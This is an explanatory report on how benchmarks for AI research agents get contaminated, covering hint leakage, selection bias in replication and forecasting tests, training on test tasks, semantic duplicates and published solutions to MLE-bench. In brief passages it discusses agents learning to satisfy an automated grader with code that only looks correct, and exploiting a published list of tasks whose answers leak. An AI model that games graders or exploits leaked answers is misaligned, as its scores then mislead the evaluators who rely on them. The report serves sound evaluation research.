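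The two effects multiply. A researcher who tries all ten ideas, writing one new program for each and starting again from the top if none works, will need an average of 15.5 attempts, compared with two for someone who knows the right idea.

The assumption that half of all programs are wrong is plausible. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) gave agents a research paper and its code with some functions deleted, and asked them to restore the functions and reproduce the results. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. After debugging, 29.1% of runs reached a working state, but only 18.6% ended with correct code. Some programs therefore ran without crashing but gave wrong results, which are harder to notice than a crash.

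Kim and colleagues deleted all numerical results from the papers to prevent copying. But they had chosen only papers that other researchers had already replicated. An agent that knew this could conclude that any disappointing result was its own mistake.

### Hints about how to train GPT-2 faster

Muon came from a contest called the NanoGPT Speedrun. Participants train a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, until its prediction error falls to a fixed level. The record goes to the program that does this fastest on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the record time from 45 minutes to less than three.

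Zhao and colleagues turned the series of records into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent receives the program that held one record and tries to make it faster. If that program takes $t_i$ seconds, the next human record takes $t_{i+1}$, and the agent's program takes $t'$, the agent has recovered this fraction of the speed-up:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_i - t'}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

An agent that cuts a ten-minute run to nine minutes, when the human record was eight, scores 50%.

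In some runs, the researchers told the agent nothing about the human improvement. In others, they gave it pseudocode (an informal outline of the changed program), a prose description, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. They ran four models with five search procedures, three times each, for 6,840 runs in total. The table gives average results for two of the models, with ranges across the five search procedures.

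| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38% | 20–28% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The prose description is the hint that comes closest to revealing only the main idea and the fact that it worked, and it helped o3-mini little or not at all. Pseudocode at least doubled o3-mini's score. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced many bugs. Without a hint, it often left the program unchanged, which didn't make the program worse.

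So these models gained more from learning how to make the change than from learning what to change. This fits the bug example, where knowing the right idea does little for someone who can't write a correct program for it. The models date from early 2025 or before. A more capable agent that usually gets the program right would probably gain more from learning what to change, since choosing the idea would be a larger part of its problem.

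None of the hints isolates indirect leakage, because even the prose hints explain something about the method. An evaluator could isolate it by giving every agent the same list of ten possible changes, each described in equal detail, and telling only half of the agents which one set the record. Any difference between the two groups would then come only from knowing which change worked. The other agents might still recognise the change, because many of the records may have appeared before the models' training ended, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

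### When the news is part of the task

A replication task discloses the method on purpose, so it is not a fault that the task also reveals that the method works. An engineer who implements a published method knows this too.

The disclosure does limit what a replication score can show. Researchers have to decide whether a run failed because of a bad idea or a bad program, and an agent never faces that decision if every task has a method that works. A benchmark could restore that decision by including methods that failed when careful people tried them. If half of the tasks used such methods, an agent with no other information would start with $q = 0.5$. Under the assumptions of the bug example, it would put the probability of a bug at 67% after a failure. It would then need to look for evidence instead of debugging until it got the expected numbers.

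Knowledge of what usually works is also legitimate in ordinary engineering, and it can carry over to new cases. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models themselves, with code changes that took effect only after the first 20% of training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 saw the early results and a description of each change, then predicted which of two runs would end up better. Both were right on all 36 pairs, while picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right on only 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 may well have learned from published papers what such changes do, but no paper had reported how these runs turned out.

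Knowing that a published method works contaminates a test when that is what the agent is supposed to work out. In a test of research judgement, the whole task is to pick the idea that will work, so an agent that already knows the outcome has nothing left to judge. Knowing the outcome also undermines a claim that the agent discovered the method.

### Predicting which of two ideas will win

Several groups have tested research judgement directly by asking models to predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The model reads descriptions of both methods, with the results removed, and predicts which one did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Its answer counts as correct only if it picks the right method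 whichever one is listed first.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and let it search for earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included at least one method published after the model's training data ended. Without the fine-tuning it scored about 52%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while panels of five human experts, deciding by majority vote, scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. The researchers also asked the experts whether they already knew the methods, and discarded three answers from people who had read about both.

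Pairs like these can leak the answer indirectly even if the model has never seen the paper. People seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a model could do well by learning to spot which description is the paper's own proposal. Wen and colleagues tested for this by separating the pairs in which the newer method won from those in which the older one did. A model that always picked the newer method would get every pair in the second group wrong. Their system was about equally accurate on both groups, which is good evidence that it wasn't simply picking the newer method.

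Subtler cues are harder to exclude. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might distinguish the system's favourites, and kept 289 of them. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% where it didn't. For an emphasis on new conceptual frameworks, which one might expect in a description of a paper's own method, the figures were 81.6% and 61.2%. Such cues could explain part of the system's success, though it still did better than chance without their help.

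The best check used ideas that nobody had published. An earlier study had paid researchers to carry out 35 new ideas, half from a language model and half from human experts, averaging 103 hours of work per idea. Nobody had selected these ideas because they succeeded. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of the 33 usable cases (63.6%). With so few cases, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be close to 50% or close to the original 77%. We also need to compare the result with the score from making the same prediction every time. If 60% of the new ideas had lost to their baselines, for instance, always predicting a loss would have scored 60%.

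*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger collection of 11,488 pairs, built from the leaderboards of Papers With Code, a website that recorded published results. A fine-tuned model with only 8 billion weights scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5. But the training and test sets covered the same years, so the fine-tuned model could learn which kinds of method were winning at the time, information that nobody predicting the next year's results would have.

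Nearly all of their trained models also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, where the two results were furthest apart. One model began justifying its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues reply that recent ideas are often stronger. This is true of leaderboards, where people mostly publish improvements, but it wouldn't help a laboratory choose between two ideas that its staff came up with at the same time.

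When they tested the same small model on leaderboards from other fields, with papers from 2024 onwards, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. Random guessing would score 25%, because a prediction counts only if it is right with the two options shown in both orders. The new set also differed in subject and in how close the results were, so the dates can't explain the whole drop. On the test set that Wen and colleagues built, another of the small models scored 67.5% without further training, so at least some of what these models had learned was general.

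### Questions from the future

People who test forecasts of world events face the same problem. They can't wait years for each result, so they ask a model about past events and tell it to answer as if the date were earlier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to meeting a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer, the answer must be yes, because nobody could be certain of a "no" until 2040.

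This happens in real tests. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If that question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, a forecaster can infer that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. Questions that a program had written from news articles were worse. In one such collection, simple classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions by exploiting patterns in how the program had built them.

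A question about whether a new method beats an old one has a similar history, since it usually comes from a paper that reported a success. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the ideas researchers try succeed, but 90% of the ideas they publish do. An agent that realises a task comes from a published paper can raise $q$ from 0.2 to 0.9 before considering the method. After a failed run, it would then put the probability of a bug at 91% instead of 56%.

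This is the main reason a training cutoff, the date a model's training data ends, removes only part of indirect leakage. If the cutoff precedes a method's publication, the model can't have read the paper or any later work that adopted the method. But whoever builds the test selects methods that succeeded, and an agent can work out during the test what that selection implies, whatever its training data contained.

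Publication dates and training cutoffs are also less reliable than they look. Researchers often discuss a method, or post a draft, months before a conference publishes the paper. Developers announce a cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The examples of preferred answers that they later use to train the model can also contain newer information. Paleka and colleagues describe a possible case, in which a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When they stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that this could have been a guess, because October newspapers had discussed a November visit.

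If the agent can search the web, the evaluator has to control the dates of the results as well. Date filters can fail because web pages change without getting a new date, and because search engines rank old pages using what their developers and users have learned since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently, though the institute became widely known only during the pandemic. A search for old machine-learning papers could similarly favour methods that later succeeded. Wen and colleagues retrieved only papers from before June 2024, which excludes the test results but does not prevent this ranking bias.

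A model's release date is a safer limit on what it could know than its stated cutoff, provided the developer doesn't later change the weights or add news to the system prompt. To avoid selection bias, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the evaluator could have verified any possible answer by the time of the test. In machine learning, this means choosing the experiments before seeing the results and keeping every result.

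### Experiments that could have failed

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this with eight MLE-bench competitions, including Jigsaw. Three language models proposed 288 changes to existing solutions. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and for the other half to be plausible but make it worse. They then ran all the experiments. An idea's presence in the test therefore doesn't suggest that it works.

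Five models predicted the new score from the task, the current program and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the 269 usable ideas, and the weakest, Kimi K3, for 69%. Predicting the size of the change was harder. The squared correlation ($R^2$) between Opus 5.5's predictions and the results was 0.49, where 1 would mean that they lay on a straight line. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an agent that runs the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would get about 70% of the gain that the best available idea would give. In the first worked example, these models would try the ten ideas in a much better order than a random one, though they wouldn't know which one works.

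This design removes the clue in the selection of ideas, but the models may still remember other things about the competitions. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 on Jigsaw but only 0.39 on a dog breed identification competition. The many public discussions of what worked on Jigsaw could have contributed to this gap. Jigsaw's set of proposals could also have been easier, since each competition had at most 36 proposals and a few large changes can dominate the result. A model might also be able to tell from an idea's wording whether its author had been trying to improve the score.

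Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), who had earlier helped develop MLE-bench, wrote eight research tasks from scratch for *TasteVal* and kept them private. They contrast their test with retrospective ones, in which a model must rank finished papers or come up with ideas that later proved influential. In *TasteVal*, nobody knows the result of an experiment when the model chooses it. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. This separates the choice of ideas from the skill of implementing them, which the speedrunning benchmark could not do.

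Human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, after reading about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. Opus 5.5 reached a score comparable to the best human attempt in less than half the computing time (estimated ratio 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its advantage can't come from having read how these tasks turned out, unless something leaked. It may still come from general knowledge of which published methods tend to work, because none of the 540 final solutions examined, from 18 models, had a component that was new to the literature.

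The existence of a task gives away some information. Jaffe and Sherburn accept a task only if a human expert can far outperform a simple baseline within 40 hours of GPU time. A participant who knows this rule knows that at least one good idea is within reach, but still has to find it.

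## Does training on Kaggle-style or replication-style tasks contaminate the benchmark?

An agent can also raise its score on a benchmark by practising on similar competitions or papers, even if it learns nothing about the ones in the benchmark. This practice may raise the score more than it raises the ability the score is meant to measure.

Since 2025, several research groups have built environments for this kind of practice. An environment combines a task, its data, a computer to work on and an automatic grader. A developer uses it to train the agent by reinforcement learning, which means having the model attempt the task many times and adjusting its weights to make the better-graded attempts more likely.

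Practice material can be closer to the test or further from it. The table orders it for an agent that will later attempt Jigsaw.

| Training material | Example | Case for trusting the score | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test items | Jigsaw's test comments with their labels | A learner can pick up a method from worked answers | On those items, memory is enough |
| The same competition, split differently | Jigsaw's public training comments, divided anew | The agent still has to build a predictor that works on unseen comments | It has already found out what suits this dataset |
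| Other competitions in the same format | A Kaggle contest on film reviews, also scored by AUC | Human entrants practise on old contests too | Some of the skill may depend on clean data and a fixed metric |
| Other research tasks | Replicating a paper on text classification | The skill has to survive a change of format | The agent may have learned to please a similar grader |
| General programming | Repairing a faulty program from the command line | Every engineer needs this | Developers may pick the tasks that raise the benchmark score |

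Few people would defend a score from a model trained on the material in the first row, and few would object to training on general programming. The disputes are about the rows in between.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on the test data from training on the test task. A developer who trains on the test data gives the model the benchmark's own questions, which everyone agrees is wrong. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the evaluation to shape the training without including those questions. A developer might add questions and answers to the web text, rewrite documents to resemble quiz questions, or choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers accept this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but object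 that it distorts comparisons between models whose developers did it to different degrees.

They tested 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, on MMLU and GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam and the school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted this equation:

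$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $C$ is the computation used in training, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing when $\log C$ passes $c_e$, and $\alpha$ is the slope after that. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computation. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

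The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to about half a point on each test, which is not statistically significant. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not simply raised every model to the same maximum score.

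The researchers also created the gap on purpose. When they fine-tuned only the older models, those models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than their unmodified versions. The lead disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned both groups further.

Another experiment helps to rule out memorized questions as the main cause. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation as its answer. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options for the same questions and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. If they had mainly memorized the questions, they should have led in both formats. Newer models were better at multiple choice, and fine-tuning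 every model on the MMLU practice questions removed most of this lead too.

The researchers measured how much newer models had raised the best accuracy reached at each level of computation. After all the models had been given equal preparation, this improvement was about a sixth as large as before. Qwen 1.5, a model family whose developers had included question-and-answer data from the start, no longer looked better than Llama 2 or the older Pythia.

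Such training also changes what a low score means. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their training used around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat guessing at around $6 \times 10^{20}$, less than a tenth as many. The smaller models apparently knew some of the answers but couldn't handle the format. A research agent could fail similarly because it has never worked in a scaffold like MLE-bench's, so a developer who uses the test as a warning has a good reason to train the agent in the format first.

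Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and eventually everyone did it. The comparison suits rankings of models, which are fair only when the models have had equal preparation. But it doesn't show that the newer models' raw scores were false. Someone who needs mathematics problems solved and won't fine-tune a model is better off with one already trained on such problems. For that person the raw score is more useful than the adjusted one, because it measures the model as released rather than after the same preparation as its rivals.

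### Test items in other words

The distinction between test data and test task is less clear when the training data contains the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained another program that does this, with different code and variable names.

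The researchers searched Olmo 3's training data, which is public, for duplicates of benchmark problems. They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, using 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages. For each benchmark problem, they retrieved the closest matches and had a language model judge which were true duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site.

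The duplication is real, though the exact share of duplicated problems is uncertain. Checking a hundred matches gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, but it marked even the single closest match as a duplicate for 28.4% of the Codeforces problems. In a human-checked sample, it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It also missed many true duplicates, and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data.

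Text filters miss nearly all of these duplicates. Olmo 3's own filter would have removed 5.8% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. Several published filters combined would have removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. They did this with MBPP, MuSR (reasoning problems set in stories) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles). The training examples included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

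| Training examples | Half used for training | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, most altered duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

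On MuSR, the model did as well on new stories as on those it had trained on, so it hadn't just memorized answers. But it didn't improve on TrueDetective, another set of mystery puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to other items in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Under the effect-based definition, the score is clean if the reference benchmark is more MuSR stories and contaminated if it is TrueDetective.

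However, Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. The puzzles may simply have been too hard to register an improvement. The MBPP result goes the other way, since semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, by even more than on MBPP's held-out half. The standard errors are around 3 or 4 points, so the order of the two gains isn't reliable, but here the practice plainly helped beyond the benchmark. ZebraLogic is the least informative, because the researchers discovered that Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of its test set. (Olmo's developers have since fixed this.)

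The mixture in these experiments was artificial, so another experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. To match this rate for MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four altered versions of each of 125 stories. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 stories than the same models trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the comparison model got worse during training. The proportion was realistic for each story, but MuSR problems made up 5% of the whole mixture, which is a lot of practice on one kind of puzzle.

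For evaluators of research agents, this means that deleting a benchmark's own tasks from the training data doesn't make the remaining data independent of the benchmark. They also can't use a held-out half of the same benchmark to measure how far a skill generalizes, because both halves share a format.

### Environments made from Kaggle competitions

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, turned more than 200 Kaggle competitions, including Jigsaw, into environments for training and testing agents. The reward for a submission that ranks $p$th out of $N$ on a human leaderboard is

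$$s = 1 - \frac{p}{N}$$

averaged over the public and private leaderboards. This is the share of entrants the agent beats, so the training rewards almost the same thing as an MLE-bench medal. Unlike MLE-bench's agents, these can see their score after each submission.

The collection has 150 competitions for training and 50 for evaluation. Of these 200, 68 come from MLE-bench, so at least 18 MLE-bench competitions must be in the training set. Qiang and colleagues disclose their sources and present results only for models that hadn't trained in the environments. But a developer who trained an agent on the 150 competitions and then reported a full MLE-bench score would be testing it partly on competitions it had trained on.

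A new split of the data wouldn't solve this. If MLE-Dojo and MLE-bench each held back a random tenth of Kaggle's public training data for testing, about nine tenths of one project's test rows would be in the other's training data. A model probably memorizes few of these rows, since an agent seldom prints much of a large table, but it can learn what works on the dataset. After many graded attempts at Jigsaw, the model may favour a particular network and learning rate, just as if it had read them in a winner's post. The agent did learn this by experiment, but over many training runs, and the score is supposed to measure what it can find in 24 hours.

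*AceGRPO* (2026) avoids the overlap by removing all 68 MLE-bench competitions from MLE-Dojo, which leaves 134. It trains a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on these and tests it on the 22 low-complexity competitions of MLE-bench. This separates training from testing much better, but removing competitions by name can leave closely related ones behind. MLE-Dojo contains many monthly competitions from one Kaggle series on tabular data, and several weekly rounds of a COVID-19 forecasting competition. If a benchmark uses one competition from a series, the training data should exclude the others, as Jin and colleagues did when they turned winners' solutions into advice.

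Human competitors also practise on old contests, but none could match the number of attempts AceGRPO makes in training. Each of its 400 training steps includes eight attempts at each of eight tasks, for a total of 25,600 attempts, or about 190 per competition.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that developers want their models to do well on evaluations at release, so they take inspiration from those evaluations when they design reinforcement-learning tasks. He suggested that this, combined with poor generalization, could explain why models score so well on tests but are less impressive in real use. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second student to have the better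 career and thought current models were more like the first. He presented no measurements to support this explanation.

### What nine training tasks taught a small model

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on nine machine-learning tasks, five of them from MLE-bench, and tested it on ten other MLE-bench competitions. In each task, the agent starts with a working script and has 15 steps to improve it.

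The training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate attempts by GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had prompted with varied ideas so that it wouldn't keep making the same small edits. Then came reinforcement learning on single steps taken from those attempts, because running whole attempts would have taken hours. A step that caused an error earned −1, and a successful edit earned

$$\frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}}$$

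where $m_t$ is the score before the edit, $m_{t+1}$ the score after it, $m_{\text{init}}$ the starting script's score and $m_{\text{best}}$ the best human one. Neutral steps, such as reading a file, earned 0.

Before training, the model improved the scripts for the ten held-out competitions by an average of 1.6%, going by the published results for each task. After training, it improved them by 15.9%, about as much as agents running on GPT-5. The average gain on held-out competitions rose with the number of tasks in the reinforcement-learning stage, from roughly 3% with three tasks to 6% with six and 16% with nine.

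So practice on some competitions can help a lot with others, but the gains were uneven. Two competitions, one on cleaning up scanned documents and one on whales, account for 79% of the total gain. The average gain on the other eight was 4.2%. On Jigsaw, the gain was 0.01%, though no other agent in the comparison achieved much there either, probably because the starting script left little room for improvement.

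When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and applied the same reinforcement learning to a standard Qwen model, its results improved by 13% on the training tasks but got 12% worse on the held-out ones. An evaluator who looked only at the training tasks would have thought both methods worked.

Some of what carried over was skill at working in this particular environment. The researchers removed each part of the reward in turn, and performance fell most overall without the part that enforces valid output. On the whale competition, removing that part cut the gain from 72.9% to 2.8%. Producing valid actions is a real skill, since an agent can't do anything without it, but the agent might have to learn different rules in another scaffold. This skill resembles the multiple-choice skill that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

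The same problem affects comparisons with other models. Liu and colleagues report that their small model outperforms DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights but had not been trained in this environment. The comparison shows that a little training can make a cheap model useful for such tasks, but not which model would be better after the same training. Finding out would require training both models, which is far more expensive for research tasks than for multiple-choice questions, and outsiders can't train a model whose developer doesn't allow it.

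### Generated tasks, replication and general programming

Developers can also train agents on tasks that never appeared on Kaggle. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) argues that elaborate scaffolds such as AIDE raise scores without making the underlying model better at engineering. It instead uses reinforcement learning in synthetic environments to improve the model itself, so that the gain doesn't depend on one scaffold. A newly invented task has no published winning solution, but a program that generates tasks by altering real competitions may produce near semantic duplicates, so developers should report what their generator started from.

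*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) also trains agents on automatically generated environments. It tests them on MLAgentBench and on the 13 tasks of MLGym, which include captioning images, navigating a maze and finding good strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gains across such different tasks would be harder to attribute to familiarity with Kaggle, although MLGym also contains some standard exercises, such as predicting house prices.

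A developer could also build replication environments from papers that aren't in PaperBench, writing rubrics for them and rewarding an agent for its replication score. The agent would be practising implementing other people's methods, which is what PaperBench is supposed to measure. This training becomes a problem if the agent learns to satisfy the grader instead. PaperBench's best early agent earned nearly all its credit for code that a language model had approved, so an agent trained against a similar judge might learn to write code that merely looks right. Rewarding it mainly for reproduced results would reduce that risk, but each attempt would then require running the experiments.

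Researchers who generate their own tasks can also control what the training and test tasks share. In *GDPevo*, a benchmark of office work such as checking invoices, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up rules for imaginary companies and spread them across five training tasks. Five test tasks combined the rules in new ways. A model can't have learned these rules from the web, so an agent that follows them must have learned them from the training tasks. Experience with the training tasks raised accuracy on the test tasks by up to 16.4 points.

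Agents that saw the correct answers improved most reliably on new tasks at the same company, but what they learned could hurt them at other companies. Agents that saw only the scores of their own attempts learned lessons that transferred better. These agents learned by writing notes to themselves, and their weights didn't change, so the finding may not apply to Kaggle environments. Still, it suggests that training on winners' programs could have different side effects from training on scores, and that evaluators should ask developers which they used.

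General programming is even further from the benchmark. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,852 records of another model working at the command line. The records covered 1,535 tasks from 25 professional fields and averaged about 53 exchanges between the model and the computer. The researchers checked the tasks for overlap with benchmarks before training.

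Zou and colleagues' fine-tuned model improved on all 12 benchmarks they tried. It gained 14.2% and 13.9% on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a command-line test with the same task format as the training tasks. It also gained 11.7% on AutomationBench and 11.3% on VitaBench, which test other kinds of practical work. Since the gains outside the format were nearly as large, familiarity with the format can't explain most of the improvement. The researchers also had the model work on research problems for 12 hours at a time. They describe how it kept improving its first solutions, but these case studies don't show how often it would succeed.

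### Checking whether the gain transfers

An evaluator can use the same comparison to interpret a gain on MLE-bench. Suppose training in Kaggle-style environments raises an agent's score from 30 to 50. The evaluator also tests the agent, before and after training, on new Kaggle competitions and on research tasks with a different design, such as choosing experiments when nobody knows the results. All the numbers are invented, and the three right-hand columns show possible results.

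| Test | Before training | Broad skill | Contest skill | Knowledge of these competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New Kaggle competitions | 30 | 49 | 48 | 32 |
| Differently built research tasks | 30 | 48 | 33 | 31 |

If $\Delta$ is the change in a score, the share of the gain that transfers is

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{other tasks}}}{\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

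If scores on the differently built tasks rise to 48, $T$ is 18/20, or 0.9. The agent has become better at research tasks generally, so it doesn't matter much that it practised on Kaggle. If those scores rise only to 33, $T$ is 3/20, or 0.15, and about 17 of the 20 points don't carry over to other kinds of research work.

Those 17 points may still be useful. In the "contest skill" column, the agent does nearly as well on new Kaggle competitions, so a company with clean data and a clear metric can rely on the higher score. But it would be wrong to claim that the agent has become much better at research. In the last column, the higher score doesn't hold even for new competitions, probably because the agent trained on MLE-bench's own competitions or very similar ones. Without the row for new competitions, an evaluator couldn't distinguish these two cases.

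The calculation assumes that a point means the same on every test. If the tests differ in difficulty, evaluators can correct for it with reference models, as ConStat does. They should also avoid tests on which the agent starts near zero or near the level of guessing, which may be why TrueDetective failed to register a real improvement.

Chance also makes a change in score hard to measure. If the second test has 50 tasks and the agent attempts each one once before training and once after, the standard error of the change is 9 or 10 percentage points, treating attempts as independent. A measured rise of 8 points could then easily come from a true rise of 3 or 18. Ten attempts at each task would cut the standard error to about 3 points for those tasks, but would take ten times the compute. Even then, the average could depend on one or two tasks, as the *ML-Agent* result did.

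A low $T$ doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the benchmark score, because the other tasks might require abilities that Kaggle never exercised, such as deciding which problem to work on. A high $T$ can also mislead, because the developer may have trained on both kinds of task. This can happen by accident, since benchmarks share material. For example, Liu and colleagues' training tasks include house prices and CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and both are also in MLGym.

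Outsiders also rarely have the model from before the training. They can compare a finished agent's scores on the two tests, but a gap might have existed before the training. The developer has both versions, so it is best placed to run the comparison, ideally on tasks that someone else wrote and kept private until training ended.

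## What happens when solutions to the benchmark itself become public?

Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench on 10 October 2024. Since then, research groups have published agents built for it, programs those agents wrote, records of their runs, and papers about what raised the score. The training data of a 2026 model may include this material along with the accounts Kaggle winners wrote years earlier. Second-order contamination is exposure to solutions, analyses and agent records that exist only because the benchmark was released.

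### How a benchmark produces its own solutions

After a team tests an agent on the benchmark, it publishes the agent and its results. Web crawlers collect these pages for the training data of later models, developers put the lessons into the notes that come with their own agents, and agents that can search the web find the pages during a test. The next agents score higher, and their developers publish too. Competition winners usually post accounts of their solutions soon after a competition closes, but teams keep publishing agents and results for as long as people use the benchmark.

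It can also be more useful to an agent than the winners' accounts:

| Published material | What it adds to the winners' accounts |
|---|---|
| Data preparation scripts | Which rows of Kaggle's public data became the new test set |
| Programs written by earlier agents | Complete solutions that fit the benchmark's time limit and file format |
| Run records | Approaches that failed, with their scores |
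| Lists of known faults | Which tasks accidentally give away their answers |

The benchmark's maintainers have published a list of known faults. It names four competitions in which the files given to the agent reveal the answers, including one about requests for free pizza, where a username field shows whether the request succeeded. Researchers need the list to interpret the scores, but a model trained on it learns where to find the answers. Four extra medals across the 75 competitions would add 5.3 percentage points to a medal rate. The maintainers postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark because changing the tasks would have made new results incomparable with existing ones.

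MLE-bench's plagiarism detector compares an agent's code with human notebooks, so it would not detect code copied from another agent's program unless that program closely resembled one of the notebooks.

### From 17% to more than 60%

The best medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026, according to Jin and colleagues. Over this period, models improved, developers tuned their agents to the benchmark, and more material about it became public. Comparing certain pairs of leaderboard entries gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. The names in the table are competing agents.

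| Entries compared | Main difference | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4o and with o1-preview | Model | 8.6% → 17.1% |
| AIDE and R&D-Agent, both with o1-preview | Agent | 17.1% → 22.4% |
| Famou-Agent and Famou-Agent 2.0, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent version | 43.6% → 59.6% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with Gemini 3 Pro | Model | 59.6% → 64.4% |
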